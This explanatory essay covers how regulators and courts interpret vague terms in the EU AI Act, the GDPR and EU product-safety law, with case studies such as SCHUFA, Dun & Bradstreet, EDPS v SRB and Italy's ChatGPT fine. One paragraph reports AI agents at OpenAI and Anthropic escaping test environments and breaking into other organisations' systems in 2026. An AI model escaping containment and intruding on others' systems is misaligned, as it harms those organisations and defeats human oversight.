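# How courts and agencies fill gaps in vague AI statutes, and what it means for safety

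## What is a vague law, and who decides what it means?

AI safety statutes seldom list the precautions a company has to take. They use general words such as "appropriate", "reasonable" or "acceptable", and regulators, standards bodies and courts then work out what those words require. An *open term* is a word or phrase whose application to particular cases the legislature left undecided. *Gap-filling* means giving an open term a meaning that companies can follow and courts can apply. Data protection, product safety and telecommunications law all went through this process earlier. It is now under way for the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, and for a handful of newer US state laws.

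The EU AI Act, for example, exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Suppose a company trains a powerful model, keeps it from the public, and has its own engineers use it to write code and run experiments for the next model. On one reading, this is research and development, so the Act requires nothing and the company decides how well to test or confine the model. The other reading gives weight to the word "scientific". The Act's preamble treats "product-oriented" research separately and exempts it only until the product goes to market or into service. On this reading, a company working on next year's product is doing product-oriented research, and its engineers' daily use of the model counts as putting it into service, so the company has to assess and reduce the risks before the engineers get access.

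Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviews the arguments on both sides and calls it an open question whether the Act covers internal deployment, but leans towards thinking it does. That reading faces a further difficulty for general-purpose models, as opposed to the systems built on them, because the Act's scope clause mentions only "placing on the market" for these models.

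The question became urgent in the summer of 2026, when AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. In October the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, was asking both companies how they contain and test their models. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports lawyers' objection that the research exemption covers testing. By December the Commission was preparing formal investigations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Whether the companies face fines of up to 3% of yearly sales may depend on how broadly the exemption applies.

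### Four kinds of gap

People call all such wording vague, but the gaps differ, and they close in different ways.

An *ambiguous* term has two distinct meanings. The AI Act defines "putting into service" as the "supply" of a system for first use, either to the party that will use it or "for own use", but does not define "supply". If supply requires a giver and a receiver, a company cannot supply itself. Pistillo infers from other EU product laws that the word means only making available, which a company can do for its own staff. The words "for own use" make this reading much more plausible. A single high court ruling would settle which meaning applies.

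A *vague* term has one meaning, but it is unclear exactly which cases it covers. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to reduce the risk that remains after all precautions to a level that "is judged to be acceptable". Suppose a screening tool wrongly rejects 2% of qualified women and 1% of qualified men. Informed people will disagree about whether that risk is acceptable, and a ruling on this tool would settle little about the next one, where the figures are 1.5% and 1%. Clarifying the term therefore takes many decisions, unless someone sets a numerical limit.

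*Silence* means that a law has no wording for a case its drafters did not foresee. The AI Act, for example, does not define an AI agent. The European Commission says on its help desk for the Act that agents are not a separate category, but that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are enough to cover them. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) describes a second case. Researchers routinely post code and models alongside their papers on sites such as GitHub. The drafters did not account for this practice, and researchers who follow it may be liable under the Act despite its stated aim of leaving science alone.

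In *delegation*, the legislature leaves a gap on purpose, stating an aim and naming someone else to supply the detail. *Between Regulatory Fixity and Flexibility in the EU AI Act* (Larsson, Hildén and Söderlund, 2024) identifies several such devices in the drafts of the Act: codes of conduct, "delegated" and "implementing" acts (binding rules that the Commission issues under powers the statute gives it), and harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Delegation leaves little doubt about who may fill the gap, whereas with ambiguity, vagueness and silence, that question is often much of the dispute.

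One phrase can leave several gaps. "Scientific" is vague about where science ends and product development begins, and the drafters may not have anticipated companies running unreleased models in-house for months.

### Why legislatures leave them

The most respectable reason for writing a vague law is that legislators don't yet know enough to write a precise one. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Researchers at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model", for a model that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks, in August 2021, and ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Larsson and colleagues show that the European Parliament's version of June 2023 used the term, but a text leaked in January 2024 used "general-purpose AI models" instead. Detailed requirements written in early 2021 would have suited a different technology. Larsson and colleagues cite the legal scholar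 Gregory Mandel's point that nobody may be able to understand the risks of a new technology until it has developed further.

Vague wording also helps a bill win votes, because opposing camps can both support it and continue their argument elsewhere. The 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act required providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2024) point out in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* that this is an exacting test with no room for considerations of cost. The Parliament's amendments took a quite different approach. The final text replaces "possible" with "technically feasible" and keeps the phrase "judged to be acceptable" without specifying who judges.

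Legislatures also use open wording to help their laws last. Larsson and colleagues note that people still use Sweden's 1915 Contracts Act to decide what counts as reasonable conduct in making a contract, although nearly everything about how they make contracts has changed. Open wording doesn't always prevent early amendment, though. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, about two years after passing it, through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

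### Rules and open-ended duties

A *rule* fixes in advance what the law requires, such as reporting an incident within 72 hours. An *open-ended duty*, such as taking reasonable measures, leaves that for later judgment. (Legal theory calls this a "standard", but AI regulation needs that word for technical documents.) *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the classic economic comparison of the two by the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow, treats the difference as one of timing, whether the law gets its content before people act or after. His *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997) gives an example. A rule might list the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply. An open-ended duty would forbid the release of hazardous substances, and a court would decide afterwards whether the substance released was hazardous.

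Somebody has to find out which substances are dangerous in either case. Under the rule, the government does the research once. Under the open-ended duty it writes a single sentence, and the research falls to every company that wonders what the sentence means and every court that hears a case. So a rule costs more to write and an open-ended duty costs more to apply. Let F be the extra cost of writing the rule, s the saving each time somebody applies it, and n the number of applications. In this simplified form of the argument, the rule is cheaper when

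n × s > F

As a hypothetical example, if a rule costs €5 million more to write than an open-ended duty but saves €50,000 in legal advice and court time per application, it pays for itself after 100 applications. Rules therefore suit situations that recur often in much the same form, while open-ended duties suit rare and varied ones. People are also more likely to do what the law requires if they can find out cheaply what that is. When a court decides this only after people have acted, its decision comes too late to guide them.

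Kaplow argues that rules can be more finely tuned than open-ended duties, though many lawyers assume the opposite because a judge applying an open-ended duty can consider everything. Tax codes consist of rules, and they draw far more distinctions than a jury would if asked to name a fair tax. The line between rules and open-ended duties also isn't sharp. If everyone knows that courts will rely on a recent government study of dangerous substances, the study works almost exactly like a rule, whatever the statute's wording. This is why a regulator or a committee of engineers can fill gaps in a statute, turning an open-ended duty into something close to a rule without the legislature amending the text.

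Fast technical change makes writing a detailed rule less worthwhile, because the n in the formula counts only the applications that occur while the rule still fits. At 25 cases a year, the hypothetical rule above needs four years to pay for itself. If the technology outgrows it in two, half the money is lost, and until someone repeals the rule, it covers harmless conduct and misses dangerous conduct. n is also low because few companies build the most capable models. Both the pace of change and the small number of companies favour open-ended duties.

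Technological change also makes vague laws work less well. In a settled field, each judgment serves as a precedent, so later parties pay less to learn what the duty means, and the duty gradually becomes something like a rule. But companies may learn very little about the models they are building in 2029 from a judgment that year about a model from 2026, and they would have to pay for the research again. Much depends on which part of the problem stays the same, since a list of required tests goes out of date as the technology changes but a deadline for reporting incidents does not. The cost comparison also assumes that a judgment after the event still does some good, which holds better for a polluted stream than for a harm too large for any company to pay for.

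### Who fills the gaps

| Gap-filler | Product | Who can start the process | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Binding rule | The regulator, where the statute gives it the power | Binds everyone the rule covers, unless a court strikes it down |
| Regulator | Guidance | The regulator, at any time | Does not bind courts |
| Regulator | Settlement | The regulator, by opening a case; the company must agree | Binds the company that signs |
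| Standards body | Technical standard | Its members or, for a harmonised standard, the Commission | Voluntary, unless a law or contract makes it compulsory |
| Court | Judgment | A regulator, a company or an injured person who brings a dispute | Binds the parties; a high court's reading also governs or guides later cases |
| Industry | Custom | Nobody in particular | Binds nobody, but can serve as evidence of what is reasonable |

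Making binding rules is much like passing a law, with drafts and consultations, and it often ends in a lawsuit. Guidance, such as the Commission's answer about AI agents, is quicker, but a court may later disagree with it. In a settlement, a company under investigation promises certain practices and the regulator closes the case. Competitors then study the terms to infer what the regulator expects, although a judge may never have ruled on whether the law required them.

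Standards bodies are organisations that write documents on how to design, test or manage a product. Their committees include many engineers from the affected companies. In the EU, a product that follows a harmonised standard can receive a presumption of conformity, which means it counts as meeting the matching legal requirement unless somebody shows otherwise.

Courts cannot act until somebody brings a case, but they have the last word on what a statute means. A national court in the EU that is unsure what an EU law means can send the question to the Court of Justice as a preliminary reference. In the US, there is a long-running dispute over deference, which is how far judges should accept a regulator's reading because it is the regulator's.

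Following custom, or what companies in a trade ordinarily do, can help a defendant but doesn't always protect it from liability. In the 1932 *T.J. Hooper* case, a US appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for lacking working radios that would have received storm warnings, even though most of the trade did without them.

The last column of the table simplifies what happens in practice. Larsson and colleagues observe that EU courts take non-binding instruments into account, and that some supervisors, such as the European Banking Authority, expect companies to follow guidelines to demonstrate compliance. A bank that ignores such a guideline breaks no law, but it still has to justify its choice to its supervisor.

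Guidance meant to fill gaps in a law can also be vague. The AI Act provides for a code of practice, which providers of general-purpose models can voluntarily follow to show compliance. Signatories may proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks (roughly, large-scale dangers from the most capable models) are acceptable. The code adds specific things to check, such as whether the model can automate AI research, but the test still centres on the word "acceptable", which is itself open to interpretation.

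### How vague is too vague

A law can be too vague for a court to apply. In the US, the constitutional guarantee of due process requires fair notice, which means a law must be clear enough for ordinary people to know what it forbids. It also must not leave enforcement to the whim of officials. A court can refuse to apply a law that fails either requirement. The EU's principle of legal certainty has much the same effect, and its Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids punishment for an act that was not an offence at the time. Courts usually tolerate more vagueness in business regulation. The US Supreme Court explained in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) that companies can be expected to read the law before they act, and may be able to ask the regulator what it means. Courts have long upheld words like "reasonable" on that basis.

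Elon Musk's company xAI has made this argument against two state AI laws. In April 2026 it sued over Colorado's AI Act, which it called "unconstitutionally vague" for failing to adequately define terms such as "algorithmic discrimination". It also said the vagueness "invites arbitrary enforcement", according to Mealey's report *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act*. A magistrate judge paused enforcement on 27 April, about two months before the law was to take effect, according to Privacy World's *Colorado AI Act* (2026). Such a pause preserves the status quo during a case and does not decide whether the law is vague.

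California's law requiring developers to publish a summary of their models' training data fared better. xAI asked the court to block it, arguing among other things that it was too vague, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). The judge refused in March. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win but did not find it likely on the information before him. He wrote that the company had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI has appealed.

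Fair notice gives regulators a reason to publish their interpretations early. A company that had the regulator's guidance can hardly claim it lacked notice, even though the guidance does not bind the court. That defense is strongest in a law's first years, before anyone has clarified its vague terms. A regulator should expect it if its first big case relies on a contested interpretation, and the Commission may soon bring such a case over the research exemption.

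## How did the GDPR's open terms get their meaning?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, replaced a 1995 directive and has applied since 25 May 2018. It covers *personal data*, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Most of its duties fall on the *controller*, the company or public body that decides why and how to use the data. A controller needs a legal basis for using the data, such as the person's consent or a "legitimate interest" of its own that the person's interests do not override. It must protect the data with "appropriate" security. When a computer makes an important decision about someone, the controller must give that person "meaningful information about the logic involved".

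The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016, six and a half years before ChatGPT came out. Regulators and courts have since had to work out what its open terms mean, and then apply them to a technology the drafters did not have in mind.

### From guidelines to rulings

Regulators were the first to interpret the GDPR's open terms. The Article 29 Working Party, a joint committee of national data protection authorities under the 1995 directive, issued guidelines on automated decisions in October 2017. It revised them in February 2018, so companies could read the revised version three months before the GDPR applied. The committee's successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), endorsed the guidelines in May 2018 and has published many more.

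National authorities issue decisions against particular companies. A company active in several EU countries deals mainly with the authority in the country of its main EU office, which becomes the *lead authority*. Lawyers call this the one-stop shop. The lead authority investigates and drafts a decision, the other authorities can object, and the EDPB settles any dispute they cannot resolve. The company can then challenge the decision in a national court, and so can a person whose complaint the authority has rejected. A preliminary reference to the Court of Justice usually adds well over a year, and the national court must then apply the answer to the facts.

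Regulators therefore publish guidelines years before the Court rules, and companies that follow them risk the Court later disagreeing with the regulators, as it sometimes has.

### When a credit score counts as a decision

Article 15 of the 1995 directive gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing that evaluates, for example, their work or creditworthiness. Article 22 of the GDPR keeps most of this wording. It allows such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents, and in each case the person must have safeguards, such as the chance to have a human review the decision.

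The obvious way round this is to have an employee click "approve" on whatever the computer recommends. The 2018 guidelines dealt with that by requiring the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the outcome, so that the review is more than a token gesture. The law was less clear about cases where one company calculates a score and another makes the decision. In 2014, under the old law, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that scoring led to an automated decision only if the lender relied exclusively on the score, with no further review of its own.

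The case that changed this began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving a negative report from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. She demanded that SCHUFA tell her what data it held about her and delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. In October 2018 she complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, which rejected the complaint in June 2020. She went to court, and in October 2021 the judges in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score can itself be an automated decision.

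In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA case, that producing a credit score can count as a "decision" under Article 22. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the Court's first opportunity to interpret that article. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the judges read the word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. They also found that the score affected OQ significantly enough for Article 22 to apply, because the German court had found that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases where the score is too low.

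The judges also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would owe the customer no explanation, and the bank would owe one it could not give, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Splitting the work between two companies would have left the customer without an explanation. The Court therefore held that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which someone else "draws strongly" in deciding whether to enter into a contract. By the same reasoning, a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants could fall under Article 22 if employers nearly always follow the ranking.

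The ruling replaced one vague term with another, "draws strongly". A bank that refuses 95% of low scorers clearly draws strongly on the score, but it is much less clear whether one that refuses 60% does. The Court also said very little about "solely". Nobody disputed that condition, because SCHUFA's software calculated the scores without human involvement. Companies still rely mainly on the 2018 guidelines to decide how much a human reviewer has to do. The Court did not decide whether OQ's own score was lawful. That depended on whether a German statute on scoring could authorise it, which the Court left to the judges in Wiesbaden.

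### What counts as an explanation

In 2016, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would in effect create a right to an explanation of decisions made by algorithms. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right existed. The right "to obtain an explanation of the decision" appears only in the GDPR's preamble, which is not binding by itself. The binding articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved", which Wachter and her colleagues took to mean a general account of how the system works. Later that year, Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles argued instead that information is meaningful only if people can use it, in particular to contest the decision.

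Suppose a lender's software rejects a loan applicant. Under the narrow reading, the lender only has to say that it considers income, address and payment history. Under the broad reading, it has to say something like "you would have got the loan without the two missed payments last spring".

The dispute reached the Court of Justice through a case about a €10-a-month mobile phone contract in Austria. The operator refused the contract to a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, claiming trade secrecy, and lost in October 2019. It then disclosed nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the company had already done enough.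 There were strong signs that the information it had sent CK was wrong, because it suggested that her credit was very good, while the assessment given to the operator implied that she couldn't afford €10 a month.

CK sued again. This time the court in Vienna appointed an expert, who concluded that CK needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges within which people receive the same value. So that she could check this information, the company would also have to provide a list of scores it had calculated with the same formula over about a year. The Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice in February 2022. The Court of Justice paused the case that December to wait for the SCHUFA ruling, resumed it in February 2024 and decided it a year later.

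In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU Court of Justice found "a genuine right to an explanation". It reasoned, much as Selbst and Powles had, that people cannot contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it. It also relied on the sentence in the preamble that Wachter and her colleagues had discounted. The company has to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can tell which of their data it used and how. Complexity does not excuse the company from this duty, which is demanding for machine learning models whose results even their developers cannot fully trace.

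The Court did not accept the expert's whole list, however. It ruled that neither a formula nor a description of every step is enough, because most people could not follow either. It suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the outcome. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed this type of explanation in 2017. If trade secrets are involved, the company must show them to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally denied access in such cases, and the Court ruled that out.

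The Court cited the 2018 guidelines in support of its reading, including their advice that companies should find simple ways to explain the criteria and need not disclose the full algorithm. A company that followed this advice in 2018 was therefore already close to what the Court would require seven years later.

### Data that are personal for one company and not for another

The GDPR applies only to personal data, so its definition of that term matters more than any other. The word "identifiable" makes the definition hard to apply because it leaves open who must be able to identify the person.

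Patrick Breyer, a German politician and privacy campaigner, objected to federal websites storing their visitors' IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the internet. A website operator could not identify a visitor from a changing address, but the visitor's internet provider could. In its *Breyer* judgment of October 2016, still under the 1995 directive, the Court of Justice held that the address was personal data for the operator if the operator had legal means of getting the information needed to identify the visitor. Lawyers read the judgment in opposite ways. Some took the *absolute* view, that data are personal for everyone as long as anybody can identify the person, while others took the *relative* view, that it depends on what the particular holder of the data can do.

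Settling the point took nearly nine more years. In 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, intervened in the collapse of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It then invited shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. The SRB replaced the name on each comment with a random code, a technique called *pseudonymisation*, and in June 2019 it passed 1,104 comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the SRB could match the codes to names. Several commenters complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte, and in 2020 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them. The EU's General Court annulled that decision in 2023, and the EDPS appealed. The EDPB supported the appeal, while the European Commission supported the SRB, so EU bodies publicly disagreed over the law's most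 basic definition.

In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the Court held that coded data may not be personal for a recipient that can neither undo the coding nor work out the names in some other way, such as by cross-checking other sources. It rejected the regulators' argument that coded data remain personal in anyone's hands simply because a key exists. *Case C-413/23 P, EDPS v. SRB*, a case note in the *Global Privacy Law Review*, treats the ruling as explicit confirmation of the relative view.

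The SRB still lost on the duty to inform. That duty arises when an organisation collects the data, and the SRB could identify the people concerned at that point, so Deloitte's inability to identify them made no difference. The Court sent the case back to the General Court, according to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). The ruling concerns a parallel regulation for EU institutions, but the Court reads the definition of personal data the same way in both laws.

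Companies now have to ask what they, and anyone they share the data with, could reasonably do to identify people. The test takes account of available technology, so the answer can change over time. Comments that nobody could trace in 2019 may become personal data once AI tools can match them to other texts by the same writer.

### ChatGPT in Italy

Regulators had to apply these terms to language models before the Court had ruled on any of the three cases from 2023 and 2025. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT led to a data breach. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI had no recognised main office in the EU, so the Garante did not have to wait for a lead authority. In April it set out what the company had to do. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports that OpenAI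 made its privacy policy more visible and gave people in the EU a form to refuse the use of their data for training. OpenAI also introduced age checks. The ban and these changes came within weeks, without a judgment on what the GDPR required.

The formal case was much slower. The Garante opened proceedings in January 2024 and decided that November to fine OpenAI €15 million, mainly because the company had started training its models on personal data without first identifying a legal basis and had not properly informed the people concerned. The Garante also ordered a six-month public information campaign in the Italian media. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount.

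A year later the same court, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), annulled the decision without examining whether OpenAI had broken the law. In February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened its proceedings, the Irish authority had formally recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's EU establishment. The Garante argued that it had sent Ireland the violations that were still continuing and kept only those that had ended by then. The judge held that it should have handed the case to Ireland at that point.

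The GDPR does not say what happens when a company acquires an EU office halfway through a case. In a case over a €15 million fine, the judge filled this gap with a non-binding EDPB opinion from 2019, which decided the outcome. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless there is already a final decision. The judge acknowledged that the opinion is not a primary source of law but called it an authoritative guide to interpretation.

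*Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the ruling, warns that Ireland may have no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment, in which case nobody can now punish it. A dozen authorities are investigating DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company without an EU office, and on the Rome court's reasoning it could end all of those investigations by opening one. But the judge had a practical argument. If an authority's power depended on whether a violation had ended, a court would have to examine the substance of the case to determine which authority could decide it. According to the commentary, the Court of Justice may have to settle the matter.

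The annulled fine was the only final GDPR decision in Europe on the launch of generative AI, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany opened investigations in 2023, but none had published a final decision on that period three years later.

### The EDPB's opinion on AI models

Ireland's authority mostly negotiated. In June 2024 it got Meta to pause plans to train language models on public Facebook and Instagram posts. In August it went to the Irish High Court to stop X from using posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X gave up the practice before the court ruled. On 4 September 2024 the Irish authority asked the EDPB a set of general questions to settle what the law required, noting that the national authorities had no common position.

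The GDPR gives the EDPB eight weeks for such an opinion, plus six for complex matters. The EDPB used nearly all of that time and adopted *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) on 17 December. That was about three and a half months after the request and two years after ChatGPT's release, which is fast for this field.

The EDPB said that a model trained on personal data can itself contain personal data, because information about people may remain "absorbed" in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract such information from it or obtain it by asking the model questions. The EDPB also said that a developer can rely on a legitimate interest instead of asking millions of people for consent, if the interest is lawful, clearly stated and real, if there is no less intrusive way to pursue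 it, and if people's own interests do not outweigh it. That last condition depends partly on what people could reasonably expect, for instance whether they know that their data are online.

The Irish authority also asked what happens to a model whose developer trained it unlawfully. If the developer has since made the model anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation, and the earlier violation should not affect that operation. If the model still contains personal data, the effect of the violation depends on the case. Another company that wants to use such a model should check how the developer built it, and check more thoroughly where the risks are greater.

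The opinion leaves national authorities to decide most of the hard questions case by case, including whether a model is anonymous, whether safeguards are adequate, and whether unlawful training makes later use of the model unlawful. It does not cover some topics, such as automated decisions and sensitive data like health records or political opinions. The gap on sensitive data is serious because text gathered from across the web is bound to contain some. The EDPB itself cites a 2023 Court of Justice ruling that if a company collects sensitive and other data in bulk and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban on using sensitive data, unless an exception applies.

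Nine months later, the SRB ruling complicated matters by allowing a company that runs someone else's model to argue that it holds no personal data, even if the developer does, because it has no realistic way to extract any.

Meta resumed training in May 2025, with clearer notices, an easier way to object and filters on the model's output. As in Italy, the company changed its product under pressure from a regulator, and the legal question stayed open.

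### Why cross-border cases stall

Many large technology companies have their main EU office in Ireland or Luxembourg, so a few authorities handle much of the work. The GDPR sets short deadlines for the last steps of a cross-border case but none for the lead authority's investigation. Each country also has its own rules on who may see the file and when the authority must hear the parties. The other authorities usually see the lead authority's reasoning only when it circulates a draft, so they may find out after years of work that they disagree with its whole approach.

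On the day the GDPR began to apply, noyb, a privacy group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, filed complaints against Facebook and Instagram for making users accept personalised advertising as part of their contract. In its draft decision, the Irish authority accepted Meta's argument that the contract was a valid legal basis. Other authorities objected, and the EDPB overruled the Irish authority in December 2022. The Irish authority then fined Meta €390 million, more than four and a half years after the complaints were filed.

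Courts can overturn a regulator's fine on appeal. Luxembourg's data protection authority fined Amazon €746 million in 2021 over targeted advertising. The Cross-Border Data Forum reports that a court annulled the fine in March 2026 because the authority had not properly assessed fault and proportionality, although the court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law.

In November 2025, the EU adopted a regulation on GDPR procedure that applies from April 2027. Lead authorities will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, or 12 months under a simpler procedure. In the most complex cases, they can extend the 15 months by up to 12 more. They will have to send the other authorities a summary of the key issues early on, so that disagreements emerge before the investigation is finished. Across the EU, complaints will have to meet the same conditions, and the parties will have the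 same rights to a hearing.

This should help with cases like noyb's, but it doesn't shorten court proceedings. OQ's complaint against SCHUFA was a purely German matter, and the ruling came 62 months after she complained. The authority took about 20 of those months and the courts took the rest.

### Did the open wording work?

The argument for open terms is that they let the law reach technology its drafters had not seen. The Garante stopped ChatGPT in Italy four months after its release, and no parliament had to amend the law first. The broad word "decision" allowed the Court to close the loophole that credit bureaus had used. The right to an explanation applies to a neural network as much as to a simple scoring formula.

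The argument against leaving the GDPR's terms open is that courts took so long to interpret them. A rule on solely automated decisions had been in EU law for 28 years before the Court of Justice first interpreted it. Companies waited nearly seven years after the GDPR took effect to learn what "meaningful information" is, and over seven to learn whether coded data are always personal. By then, the Court had still not settled whether developers may train language models on people's public posts without asking them, although several of the world's largest companies had built products on the assumption that this is legal.

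Both assessments are right, but one concerns regulators and the other concerns courts. Regulators reached the new technology quickly because they could act while the law's meaning was still in dispute, and because companies preferred changing a product to losing a market. Courts settled the law's meaning late, mostly in cases about credit scores and coded comments. But regulators' decisions bind only the company concerned and may not hold up on appeal, as the Garante found.

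### Attempts to rewrite the definitions

The legislature can also settle a term itself. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. According to Millendorf's *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation*, it would add three sentences to the definition of personal data. Information would not be personal data for a company that cannot itself identify the person, even if a later recipient could.

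The Commission presented this as following the SRB ruling, but the last part goes further than the judges did. They had said that a company may itself be handling personal data if it passes the data to someone who can identify the people. The EDPB and EDPS opposed the new definition in a joint opinion, according to GRC Report's *EU Data Watchdogs Back Digital Omnibus Simplification*.

The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council, have not accepted the new definition either. A compromise text from February 2026 dropped it, along with changes to Article 22 and to the definition of scientific research, according to the digital rights group EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). France welcomed the decision to keep the existing definition as the Court interprets it, in comments included in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026). A further compromise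 in May removed three of the Commission's four main changes to the GDPR, and in June the proposal was still before the Council, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The European Parliament must also agree to any final text. The companion proposal to amend the AI Act, which the Commission published on the same day, became law in July.

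## How did product safety law turn "safe" into requirements that can be checked?

EU product safety law is worded as vaguely as the GDPR, but engineers fill most of the gaps before a product goes on sale. The US has detailed federal standards for some products, such as cars. For other products, it relies mainly on judges and juries, who decide after an accident whether the company should have done more. The AI Act uses the EU method for high-risk AI systems.

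### From "fit for use" to a sulphur test

The European method dates from May 1985, when the member states' governments agreed on the New Approach. Earlier directives set out technical details, and every government had to agree to them, so a directive on a single type of product could take years. Under the New Approach, the law states only *essential requirements*, the results a product has to achieve. Private standards organisations then work out how a manufacturer can achieve them.

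A standard for gravel went through all the steps and later came before the Court of Justice in *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016). The underlying law, a 1988 directive, required construction products to be fit for their intended use. A well-designed building made from them had to be able to meet essential requirements such as stability and fire safety.

The Commission first sends a request to one or more of three organisations: CEN, CENELEC (for electrical products) and ETSI (for telecommunications). The request sets out what the standard must cover and when it is due. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) gives the organisation a month to say whether it accepts. In July 1998 the Commission asked CEN for standards on aggregates, the gravel and crushed rock that builders lay under floors and roads.

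A committee of experts from the national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, writes the draft standard. *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022) explains that CEN and CENELEC do not pay these experts, who work in confidence and must reach consensus before a draft can move on. The experts often start from an international standard. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) reports that almost a third of CEN's publications and 73% of CENELEC's come from the international bodies ISO and IEC.

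The national bodies then collect comments on the draft in their own countries, a stage called the enquiry. Two countries may well ask for opposite changes. The committee can look for a compromise or reject a comment, but a country may later vote against the standard if its comment is rejected. The committee can also drop the disputed passage, and the standard then fills less of the gap than the Commission asked for. After the enquiry, the national bodies hold a formal vote. Since July 2023, only they may take this decision. The EU made this change largely because companies could vote directly in ETSI. CEN approved the aggregates standard, EN 13242, in September 2002.

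At this point the standard has no special legal effect. The standards specialist Adam Leon Smith points out in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that a standards organisation could in theory adopt a text that is "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong". The Commission therefore checks the standard against its request and against the law. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity arises only then. The Commission can also refuse, or cite the standard with restrictions. A government or the European Parliament can object before or after citation, but the Commission decides how to respond.

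The Commission cited EN 13242 in March 2003, four years and eight months after its request. The fitness of a lorryload of gravel can't be tested directly, so the standard sorts gravel into categories by its maximum sulphur content and names the laboratory method for measuring it. A supplier whose gravel meets the standard may sell it anywhere in the EU with the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that the product complies with EU law. National governments may not add requirements. Germany added some for several construction products, and the Court of Justice ruled against it in 2014.

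### When there is no standard

A company doesn't have to follow a harmonised standard, and it may sell its product even when none exists. It can instead use an international standard, a national one or its own specification. But it then has to show how that document meets each essential requirement, and the authorities don't have to presume that the product complies.

Under some laws the company also loses the right to assess its own product. It must pay a *notified body*, usually a private testing firm that a government has authorised to check products against EU law. Gornet and Maxwell cite an opinion by Advocate General Laila Medina, an adviser to the Court of Justice, who argued that the extra burden of proof leaves manufacturers no realistic alternative to the harmonised standard.

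The Court ruled on a similar problem in 2012, after a private German association withdrew its certificate for copper pipe fittings made by Fra.bo, an Italian company. German law presumed that certified fittings were compliant, and uncertified ones were very hard to sell. The Court held that the association had to obey the EU's rules on free movement of goods, much as a public authority would, because it in effect decided who could sell fittings in Germany.

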